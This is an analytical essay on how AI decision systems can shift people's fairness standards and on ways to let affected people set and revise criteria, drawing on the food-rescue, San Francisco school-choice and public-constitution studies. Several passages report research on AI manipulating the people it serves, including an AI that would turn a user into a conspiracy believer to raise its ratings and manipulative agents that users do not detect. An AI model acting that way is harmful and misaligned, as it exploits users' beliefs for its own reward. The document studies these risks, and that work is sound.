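Other people influence our judgments too. In *Neural mechanisms underlying social conformity in an ultimatum game*, participants changed their first decision about an offer 20 percent of the time when others disagreed with it, compared with 11 percent when others agreed. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) found that a language model's counterarguments changed moral judgments, but it had no comparison group that heard counterarguments from a person, so the effect may not be specific to AI. A widely used system is unusual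 because it can push millions of people in the same direction and then learn from their answers.

### What people get used to

A system can change people's standards of fairness without giving anyone advice. If a lender's system almost never approves casual workers, people may start to see a loan to one as a favour and stop expecting an explanation for a refusal.

One of Glickman and Sharot's experiments shows how quickly AI-generated images can change people's expectations. They asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for photographs of financial managers, and 85 percent of the results showed White men. The 100 participants picked a White man as the most likely financial manager 32 percent of the time before seeing these images and 38 percent of the time afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no significant change. Participants were judging who usually holds the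 job, not who deserves it, but a hiring panel could easily let the first judgment influence the second.

In a small brain-imaging study, *Neural correlates of decision making after unfair treatment*, 27 participants played a fair and an unfair version of the ultimatum game in different orders. Those who began with the unfair version rejected 19 percent of offers, compared with 35 percent for those who began with the fair one. Being treated unfairly first seems to have lowered people's expectations.

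AI may also weaken a norm by changing whom people think they are dealing with. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), participants rated their concern for equality at 3.26 out of 4 when the other player decided personally, but at 2.98 when an AI decided on that player's behalf. They also offered less money when the AI decided. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, a later article, found that AI partners led to decisions that reduced payoffs in all five games. Neither result shows that a society's norms have changed. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) still describes the effect of AI on such norms as poorly understood.

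### How an error becomes the shared standard

Suppose a lender's panel thinks that applicants deserve a loan if they have at least a 60 percent chance of repaying, but a flaw in training gives the system a threshold of 75 percent. Each year the panel members, who see the system's decisions, move a fifth of the way towards it. The lender then retrains the system on a mix of old and new labels, which moves it half of the way towards the panel. If h is the panel's threshold and m the system's, then

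h_new = h + 0.2 × (m − h)

m_new = m + 0.5 × (h_new − m)

| Year | Panel's threshold | System's threshold | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 75.0 | 15.0 |
| 1 | 63.0 | 69.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 64.2 | 66.6 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 64.7 | 65.6 | 1.0 |
| In the long run | 65.0 | 65.0 | 0 |

In the end the system matches the panel, so an auditor who compared the two would find nothing wrong. But the panel would never have reached 65 percent without the flaw. If the flaw had set the system's threshold at 45 percent, both would have settled on 55. Any shared threshold is performatively stable, because once the two agree, neither causes the other to change.

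If the panel closes a share a of the gap between its threshold and the system's each year, and retraining then closes a share b of the remaining gap, the panel ends up a/(a + b − ab) of the way to the system's original threshold. Here that is one third. If retraining closed only a tenth of the remaining gap each year, the panel would end up about 71 percent of the way there, because the system would stay badly flawed for longer.

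A system that exaggerates people's bias can prevent the standard from settling. Glickman and Sharot's network, for example, turned a 3-point bias into a 15-point one. If every retrained system multiplied the panel's departure from 60 percent by five, and the panel again moved a fifth of the way towards the system's figure, a departure of 1 point would grow to more than 10 in four years.

These calculations assume that only the system influences the panel. Suppose that in the example from the table, talking to applicants also draws the members a twentieth of the way back towards 60 percent each year. Both thresholds then eventually return to 60, whatever the original flaw, but they do so slowly. After 20 years the panel's threshold would still be above 62.

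### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) argues that outside evidence may not be enough to correct people's beliefs. In its model, a group of people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity, and everyone keeps making new observations. The AI combines people's beliefs and reports the result. People treat this report as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence repeatedly.

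The outcome depends on how much weight the AI gives each person's belief (λ₁) and how much weight each person gives the AI's (λ₂), where 1 means as much as their own. With N − 1 people and one AI, the group is certain to miss the truth if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Below that threshold, the group always finds the truth in the long run. With 100 people, both weights need only exceed 0.1 to cross it. Above the threshold, confidence in the shared belief grows so fast that new observations stop making a difference. Qiu and colleagues add that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group, so a system with millions of users doesn't automatically cross the threshold.

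The researchers also used a language model to simulate 100 people. Each simulated person held an opinion on a controversial topic, such as population decline, and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that had learned its views from the group. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. However, the researchers made convergence more likely by telling the simulated people to trust the authority and by using the same language model for everyone.

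Their real-world evidence comes from a year of ChatGPT use, with about 838,000 conversations from 167,000 users. The variety of concepts related to morality, politics and religion in people's messages fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when a new model version replaced an old one. Among the most active users, updates were linked to lower variety in all six versions of the analysis, but only two results were statistically significant.

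Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, since something else may have changed at the same time. The measure is also indirect, because people who type about fewer moral topics may hold the same range of moral views as before. The hypothesis describes a real way for a standard to become fixed, but nobody has yet shown this happening to a standard of fairness.

### Earlier or later standards

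When a system has moved the panel from 60 to 65 percent, the lender has to decide which threshold to use. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows why the lender cannot settle this from the labels or the mathematics. It extends the Markov decision process so that the way a person evaluates outcomes can change, including in response to the AI's actions.

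Carroll and colleagues give an example in which an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob would now rate being shown them at −100, but as a believer he would rate each further exposure at +100. An AI that maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, because −100 + 100 + 100 is positive. The best policy by Bob's present standard is never to show him such material, while the best by his later standard is always to show it. Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best by every standard the person might come to hold.

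The lender could keep the panel's original threshold, but it would then ignore anything the members later learned. Using their latest threshold would reward a system for persuading them. Regular retraining doesn't solve the problem either, because people whom a system has influenced may sincerely ask for more of the same. The lender could also try to estimate what the panel would have thought without the system, but this would exclude any improvement in their judgment that the system helped bring about. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious.

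Under the proposed cautious option, unambiguous desirability, a policy is acceptable only if it is at least as good as having no system by every standard. Suppose a system would change only decisions about applicants with a 60 to 65 percent chance of repaying. These changes would be improvements under one standard, old or new, and mistakes under the other, so the lender could not use the system.

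Carroll and colleagues also point out that people can judge the same numbers very differently depending on the story behind them. If the AI were a teacher and Bob a reluctant student who later came to love the subject, most people would approve of the influence. The lender therefore needs a further principle for deciding which changes of mind are legitimate.

### Learning and manipulation

Technology has changed moral views before, and few people would want to reverse all of those changes. Lewis Hine's photographs of child labourers, for instance, strengthened American support for child labour laws in the early twentieth century. *Mechanisms of techno-moral change* (Danaher and Sætra, 2023) describes several ways this happens. Technology can give people new options, make a decision easier or harder, shift power within relationships or alter what people notice. A lending system could change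 views in this way by revealing that officers had refused hundreds of reliable casual workers. A panel that lowered its threshold in response would have learned something, even though the system caused the change.

*Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) takes this hope further. The philosopher John Rawls proposed choosing principles of justice as if we didn't know our own place in society. Neuman observes that a language model has no single class, race or nationality but draws on the language of many, and suggests that it might help people judge more impartially. Neuman also asks whether people would accept such advice. The experiments on chatbots suggest that many would, perhaps too readily.

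People are poor at judging whether they have learned something or been manipulated. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), agents designed to manipulate made participants rate harmful options more highly, but participants gave these agents and neutral ones similar feedback. Participants in the two-week chatbot study also did not notice that the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

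Knowing what the change depended on is more informative. The chatbot in that study could make people stricter or more lenient depending on its instructions, so the direction of the change is not evidence of which view was better. When advice changes people's judgments just as much without an argument, they are responding to its source. That can be sensible if the source has a good record, as the accurate algorithm did in the dots experiment. But checking a system's record on fairness requires a standard of fairness, and the system may already have shaped the panel's current standard.

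A lender could withhold the system's decisions from some panel members and compare their judgments with everyone else's. If only the members who saw the decisions had become stricter, the system would be the likely cause. To find out whether those members had learned something, the lender could tell them how the system had influenced them and ask both groups to exchange reasons. There would be much stronger reason to consider the new view an improvement if they still held it afterwards and had persuaded some of the other group.

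## Letting affected people set and revise the criterion

In the examples so far, the lender has chosen the panel, written its questions and decided how to use the answers, while the applicants to whom the criterion applies have had no say. People affected by a system's decisions may notice before its owner does that a label measures the wrong thing or that a standard has changed. Involving them in setting the criterion could therefore help with several of the premises.

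### Four ways of taking part

The word "participation" covers arrangements that give people very different amounts of power. A lender could offer applicants any of these:

- Consultation: the lender publishes a draft criterion, asks applicants for comments and then decides for itself.
- Elicitation: applicants' answers shape the criterion directly, but the lender picks the questions and can discard the result.
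- Shared decision power: the lender can't adopt or change a criterion unless a committee on which applicants have votes agrees.
- Contestation: a refused applicant can demand a review of the decision, and perhaps of the criterion behind it.

*Power to the People?* (2022) points out that abstaining can also be a form of participation. Surveys easily miss this, because someone who objects to the whole system may not reply.

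### A food charity's voting models

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) let the people involved in a service build its algorithm. They spent a year working with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Its dispatchers chose a recipient for each donation by hand, and on a busy day each handled over 100 donations. They often chose whatever was convenient, and 20 percent of the organisations received 70 percent of the donations. The charity wanted to distribute food more equally, but its staff were unsure how much extra driving that was worth.

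The researchers recruited 23 participants: three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (one of them a couple who took part together) and six donors. Earlier interviews had supplied the factors that people thought relevant, such as travel time, the poverty rate in the area a recipient serves, and the number of weeks since its last donation. Each participant looked at 40 to 50 random pairs of recipients and said which of the two should get a donation. An algorithm then fitted a score for each participant,

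score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

where each x is a factor and each β is the weight that best explains the participant's choices, allowing for some randomness in them.

Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rule, giving points for each factor, and then chose whether that rule or the model fitted to their pairwise choices represented them better. Ten chose the fitted model. On 50 new pairs, the fitted models predicted an average of 83 percent of people's answers and the handwritten rules 78 percent. One man from a shelter kept his own rule even though it predicted 76 percent of his answers and the fitted model predicted 90 percent. He thought that a policy should follow from principles and didn't trust his case-by-case choices. A staff member emphasised poverty and income when she wrote rules but travel time when she compared pairs, and she chose the model based on her comparisons. The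 accuracy test couldn't settle such conflicts, because it also used pairwise choices and so favoured the models trained on them.

In the finished system, each model votes on its owner's behalf by ranking all the eligible recipients for each donation. The Borda rule then combines the rankings. With m recipients, a first place earns m − 1 points, a second place m − 2, and a last place none. The dispatcher sees the twelve recipients with the most points and makes the final choice. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), an earlier paper, tried a similar method on dilemmas for driverless cars.

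### How the result depends on who votes

Suppose a donation could go to one of three pantries. Near is a short drive away in a comfortable area, Far serves the poorest neighbourhood, and Middle lies between them. Five people vote by ranking the pantries, with 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place.

- The staff member ranks them Near, Far, Middle.
- Two volunteers rank them Near, Middle, Far.
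- The donor ranks them Middle, Near, Far.
- The recipient organisation ranks them Far, Middle, Near.

Near wins easily. Then three people who eat at the pantries join the vote, and all rank Far first, Middle second and Near last.

| Who votes | Near | Middle | Far | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original five | 7 | 5 | 3 | Near |
| The original five and three clients | 7 | 8 | 9 | Far |
| The same eight, with the staff member's vote counted five times | 15 | 8 | 13 | Near |

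Adding the clients' votes completely reverses the order, although nobody has changed their mind. Counting the staff member's vote five times makes Near win again.

That weight is close to the one the charity's participants chose. All but one thought some groups should have more influence than others, and on average they gave 46 percent of the votes to staff, 24 percent to recipient organisations, 19 percent to volunteers and 11 percent to donors. Since there were only three staff members, each had about five times as many votes as someone from a recipient organisation. Participants gave staff the largest share because they thought staff knew the whole operation best.

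The people who eat the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that the charity had no contact details for these clients, who generally knew nothing about how the food reached them, so employees of the recipient organisations spoke for them. These reasons are understandable, but they don't show that clients would have voted as the employees did.

### What the food-rescue test found

The researchers ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations the charity received over five months in 2018, and compared its choices with the dispatchers'. The Gini index in the table is 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 if one gets them all.

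| | Dispatchers | Voting algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that received least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm therefore spread donations more equally and favoured poorer areas without adding to the driving. But this was a simulation, in which no dispatcher overruled the algorithm and no volunteer declined a trip. The simulation also can't show how much of the improvement came from participation, because choosing recipients at random gave an even lower Gini index of 32, and Lee and colleagues did not test an algorithm designed by the staff alone.

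Participants said including several groups made the algorithm seem fairer to them. They had volunteered, and the study had no comparison group, so other people might be harder to convince. One volunteer called the algorithm fair because people had created it together, but trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food.

### School choice in San Francisco

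San Francisco's school assignment system is also designed to satisfy people's stated preferences, on a much larger scale, though it does not learn from labelled examples. Since 2011, families have ranked as many of the city's public schools as they like, and a matching algorithm has given children the highest choices that places and priorities allow. At elementary schools, siblings of current pupils have first priority, followed by children from areas whose schools have the lowest test scores.

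The school district wanted to reduce segregation and give all children equal access to good schools. In December 2018 the school board found that segregation had increased, and voted to replace the system. Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021), in *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, investigated why the system had failed. They interviewed 13 parents, read online discussions and analysed 4,594 kindergarten applications from 2017.

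The system did very well at giving disadvantaged children the schools they preferred. Of those who had priority because of where they lived, 96 percent got their first choice, compared with 58 percent of other children. But in the schools where they enrolled, an average of 45 percent of third graders met the state's English standard, compared with 57 percent in the schools where other children enrolled. The priority did help, since only 32 percent met the standard in the average school in their own neighbourhoods.

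The rankings reflected what families could manage as well as what they wanted. One parent, who had no car and a child with special needs, said a counsellor had suggested a school three blocks uphill. If such a family ranks an easier school first and gets it, the records show the family as fully satisfied. Premise 1 fails here because the ranking records a choice made under constraints rather than a judgment that the choice was fair.

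Time also made a difference. Families with priority ranked an average of 5.5 schools and other families 11.6, though some of the first group may have stopped early because they expected to get a top choice. In theory, no family can gain by misreporting its preferences. Parents tried anyway, and they gave each other conflicting advice, some saying to list as many schools as possible and others only two. Lee and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to benefit from manipulating the food-rescue models, but San Francisco's experience suggests that people may try even when they can't benefit.

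Robertson and colleagues have less evidence about why disadvantaged families chose lower-scoring schools. Of the 12 parents who answered questions about themselves, only one reported a low income and none reported being Black. Some families may have preferred a school close to home, or one with more children from a similar background.

On October 13, 2026, almost eight years after deciding to redesign the system, the board voted 5–2 to assign children to a school near their home from autumn 2028. KQED's *SFUSD Moves Closer to Neighborhood-Based Enrollment in Historic Vote* (2026) describes the decision as going against broad support among parents for keeping their choice of schools. According to a survey of nearly 3,000 respondents reported in Maxwell's *SF School Board Approves New Neighborhood Enrollment Plan Limiting School Choice* (2026), the board's plan would meet the needs of 48 percent,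 while an alternative that let families apply to other schools with free places would have met the needs of 72 percent.

Board members who supported the change argued that free choice favours families with the time to navigate the system, which fits what Robertson and colleagues found. Parents at the meeting feared that the change would hurt lower-income families. The 2017 data also supports this fear, because about three quarters of the children with priority had used it to enrol outside the disadvantaged areas. The board plans to improve neighbourhood schools by redistributing resources, but *S.F. parents hate the school enrollment lottery* (Boehm, 2026) reports that many families doubt this will work.

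### A public constitution for a language model

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public to write principles for a language model. They built on Constitutional AI, a training method in which a written list of principles, called the constitution, guides the choice between a model's possible responses. Anthropic had written the constitution for its Claude models itself.

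The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on statements about how an AI should behave, and after 30 votes they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and statements that were offensive, irrelevant or impossible to understand, which left 275.

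To decide which statements to keep, software sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other:

score = P(agree | group 1) × P(agree | group 2)

The researchers then added statements to the list, starting with the highest-scoring, until they had 95 different ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. The lowest score on the list was about 0.72.

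*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process involves a kind of majority rule. The formula limits the majority's power, though. The larger opinion group was nearly twice the size of the smaller one. If 95 percent of the larger group and 60 percent of the smaller one agree with a statement, about 83 percent of all participants support it, but it scores 0.57 and fails. With 86 percent support in each group, it would score 0.74 and pass. A large opinion group can therefore block a principle but can't get one adopted against the other group's wishes.

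Smaller minorities can't even block a principle. Suppose a principle would harm people with a certain disability, who make up 5 percent of each opinion group. If they all vote against it and everyone else votes for it, it scores 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90 and passes comfortably.

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitution, one using the public's and the other Anthropic's. About half of the ideas in the two documents overlapped, but the public's put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and had about the same ability in language and mathematics. Across the political spectrum, its answers to political questions were 2 to 3 points less similar to those of Americans than the other model's were. The researchers think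 this is because it declined more often to give an opinion, which suggests that people can want a machine to be more neutral than they are.

The experiment shows that the public can write a constitution and that the resulting model behaves differently. It is weaker evidence that the model follows what people wrote, because Huang and colleagues did not measure this directly. They also left the model to settle conflicts between principles, so participants never said how much impartiality, for example, they would give up for kindness. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet studied how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle.

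Later projects have not given the public more power. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of over 1,000 people worldwide on how the company's models should behave. OpenAI compared the answers with its Model Spec, a public description of the behaviour it wants, found that people largely agreed with it, and changed it in response to some of the disagreements. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) studies AI systems that combine models from many contributors, and suggests those models could vote by the Borda rule, as in the food-rescue project. But the researchers built and ran the systems themselves, and they stress that their work does not implement collective governance.

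### Unrepresentative participants

All but one of the participants in the food-rescue study were white. Huang and colleagues excluded anyone who had never read about or discussed generative AI, and they could not balance their sample by race. Critics can fairly ask why anyone else should accept a criterion that these groups chose.

A company's own developers are usually a much narrower group than the participants. Organisers can also recruit better. Lee and colleagues planned to seek out minority participants and food clients for their next version, and Robertson and colleagues call for ways of taking part that require little time or money from lower-income families.

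Even a perfect random sample may not help the people a system affects most, because there may be few of them. A group that makes up 2 percent of the population will have about 20 members in a sample of 1,000. Organisers could give such groups extra votes or a veto, but someone has to decide which groups qualify. When the food charity's participants made a similar decision, they gave the most influence to the staff.

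### A menu that someone else wrote

In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue that designers settle contested questions of value when they choose how to model a problem, and that mathematics alone can't answer those questions. Much of the criterion may therefore already be set by the time people vote.

The food-rescue researchers left out each recipient's type of organisation because they feared it would trigger prejudice. Someone who thought that shelters should come before food pantries had no way to say so. Families in San Francisco could rank schools, but they couldn't use the ranking to ask for a better school nearby. Huang and colleagues rejected the statement that an AI should report illegal activity, since a constitution can't give a model the means to do that.

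The list of options can change the result of a vote even if everyone ranks honestly. In the pantry example with eight equal votes, Far beats Near by 9 points to 7. If Middle is closed that day, Far and Near tie, with four people preferring each.

One remedy is to let people write the options themselves. Participants supplied most of the statements in Huang and colleagues' project. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) goes further with a method for allocating a city's budget in which citizens first define the kinds of impact that projects should have. They then vote on how much each criterion should count, and on how much of the budget should depend on these criteria instead of on individual votes for projects. Dobbe and colleagues recommend giving affected people ways to keep raising problems during a system's development and use.

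Someone has to set the question before a vote can begin, so some choices will always come before the vote. This matters less if participants can challenge the question itself. The Amsterdam recipients' council did so when it objected to screening every welfare applicant, but the city went ahead anyway.

### Consultation without power

Amsterdam's response illustrates another common complaint, that officials ask for opinions and then do what they had already planned. In its survey form, *School Reorganization* (2026), SFUSD told San Francisco families only that their answers would "help the Board give direction". *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that people may tire of taking part if repeated consultations bring no tangible results. The next survey would then reach an even less representative group.

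Consultation sometimes leads to changes. OpenAI changed its Model Spec after its survey, and Amsterdam removed some features from its model after the council criticised them. Officials can have good reasons to depart from a survey's results. San Francisco's board, for example, is responsible for all the city's children, including those whose parents never saw the survey, and the families who answered may be those best able to use the current system.

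Sharing decision power would answer the complaint more fully, but a well-organised group could use that power to protect its own advantages. Robertson and colleagues therefore want both more participation and safeguards against powerful participants. At a minimum, an organisation could announce in advance which results will be binding and publish its reasons whenever it departs from a non-binding one. People would then know, before giving their time, how much influence they would have.

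### Asking again

Even a criterion that everyone helped to choose will become outdated. The public constitution comes from a single round of voting, and the food-rescue models are based on what 23 people thought during one year.

The simplest remedy is to repeat the elicitation on a schedule. The food-rescue study tried this on a small scale. After writing their rules, 13 participants answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain their models, and for many of them the retrained model best reflected their current thinking. Lee and colleagues also hoped to run an open system that people could join or update at any time, but in 2019 this was only a plan. According to *Current Projects*, an undated page from Lee's laboratory at UT Austin, the team is exploring ways to use the method more widely.

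A lender that repeats its questions must ask enough people to tell a real change from chance, especially since individuals often give different answers to the same question. Suppose it asks a new random sample each year whether an applicant with medical bills deserves a loan, and opinion is evenly divided. With 100 people in each sample, a difference of up to 14 percentage points between two years could easily be chance. With 400 people in each, the difference could be up to 7 points.

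Alternatively, the lender could wait for a trigger, such as a new law or a sudden rise in complaints. This takes less of people's time, but the lender has to choose triggers that detect the right kind of change. An alarm based on repayment data, for example, could miss normative drift. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* describes a process for changing individual parts of the Model Spec as the company learns from use and feedback, but the company runs the process itself. Applicants would have more control if, for instance, a petition with enough signatures forced a review, though this remains only a proposal for fairness criteria.

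### Appeals as new labels

Appeals seem a promising source of new labels because they concern real decisions and come from the people affected, but not everyone can easily pursue them. If a reviewer overturns a refusal, the lender could add the case to its training data with the corrected label. This too is mostly a proposal. In San Francisco, parents dissatisfied with a school assignment could enter further rounds, but some got the same school every time without an explanation. Others recommended visiting the enrolment office repeatedly or staying on waiting lists until ten days into the school year, which few parents with inflexible jobs could do.

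Appeals produce selective labels because they correct errors only for the people who appeal. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 100 people in each of two groups, and 40 of them appeal in group A but only 10 in group B. If every appeal succeeds, the new training data contains four times as many corrections for A as for B. The retrained system may become fairer to A but keep making most of the same errors about B.

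The lender could count each of A's corrections 2.5 times and each of B's ten times, so that each group's corrections represent 100 people. But it doesn't know how many people it wrongly refused, and those who appeal may differ from those who don't. It could learn about both by reviewing a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. Making appeals cheap and simple, as Robertson and colleagues recommend, would reduce the problem by encouraging more wrongly refused people to appeal.

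Appeals also push the criterion in only one direction, because people who wrongly receive a loan rarely complain. A lender that learned from appeals alone would become steadily more lenient, even if its standard had been right at the start. The lender also needs to record why each appeal succeeded, so that it can correct the data if the system misread someone's income, and reconsider the criterion if the reviewer thought it unfair to count medical bills at all.

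### Expiry dates and withdrawal

An expiry date would make a criterion lapse on a set date unless the people responsible renewed it. An old criterion usually stays in use until someone acts against it. In 2018, San Francisco's board decided to replace its system for assigning children to schools, but if the new one starts on time, the old one will have stayed in use for almost ten more years. A deadline would have put pressure on the board to agree on a replacement sooner, but it would not have guaranteed one, so the city would also have needed an interim rule for assigning children. Expiry dates for fairness criteria are also still a proposal.

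Organisations sometimes withdraw a system. Amsterdam ended Smart Check after its pilot, and San Francisco is abandoning its matching algorithm for most elementary school places. Public officials made both decisions, and Amsterdam stopped because the model performed badly, not because welfare recipients had objected.

If the recipients' council had held a veto, it could have stopped the city from running the pilot on real applicants. But applicants would still have faced the caseworkers, whom the city had also found to be biased. People who can withdraw a system therefore also need evidence about what would replace it.
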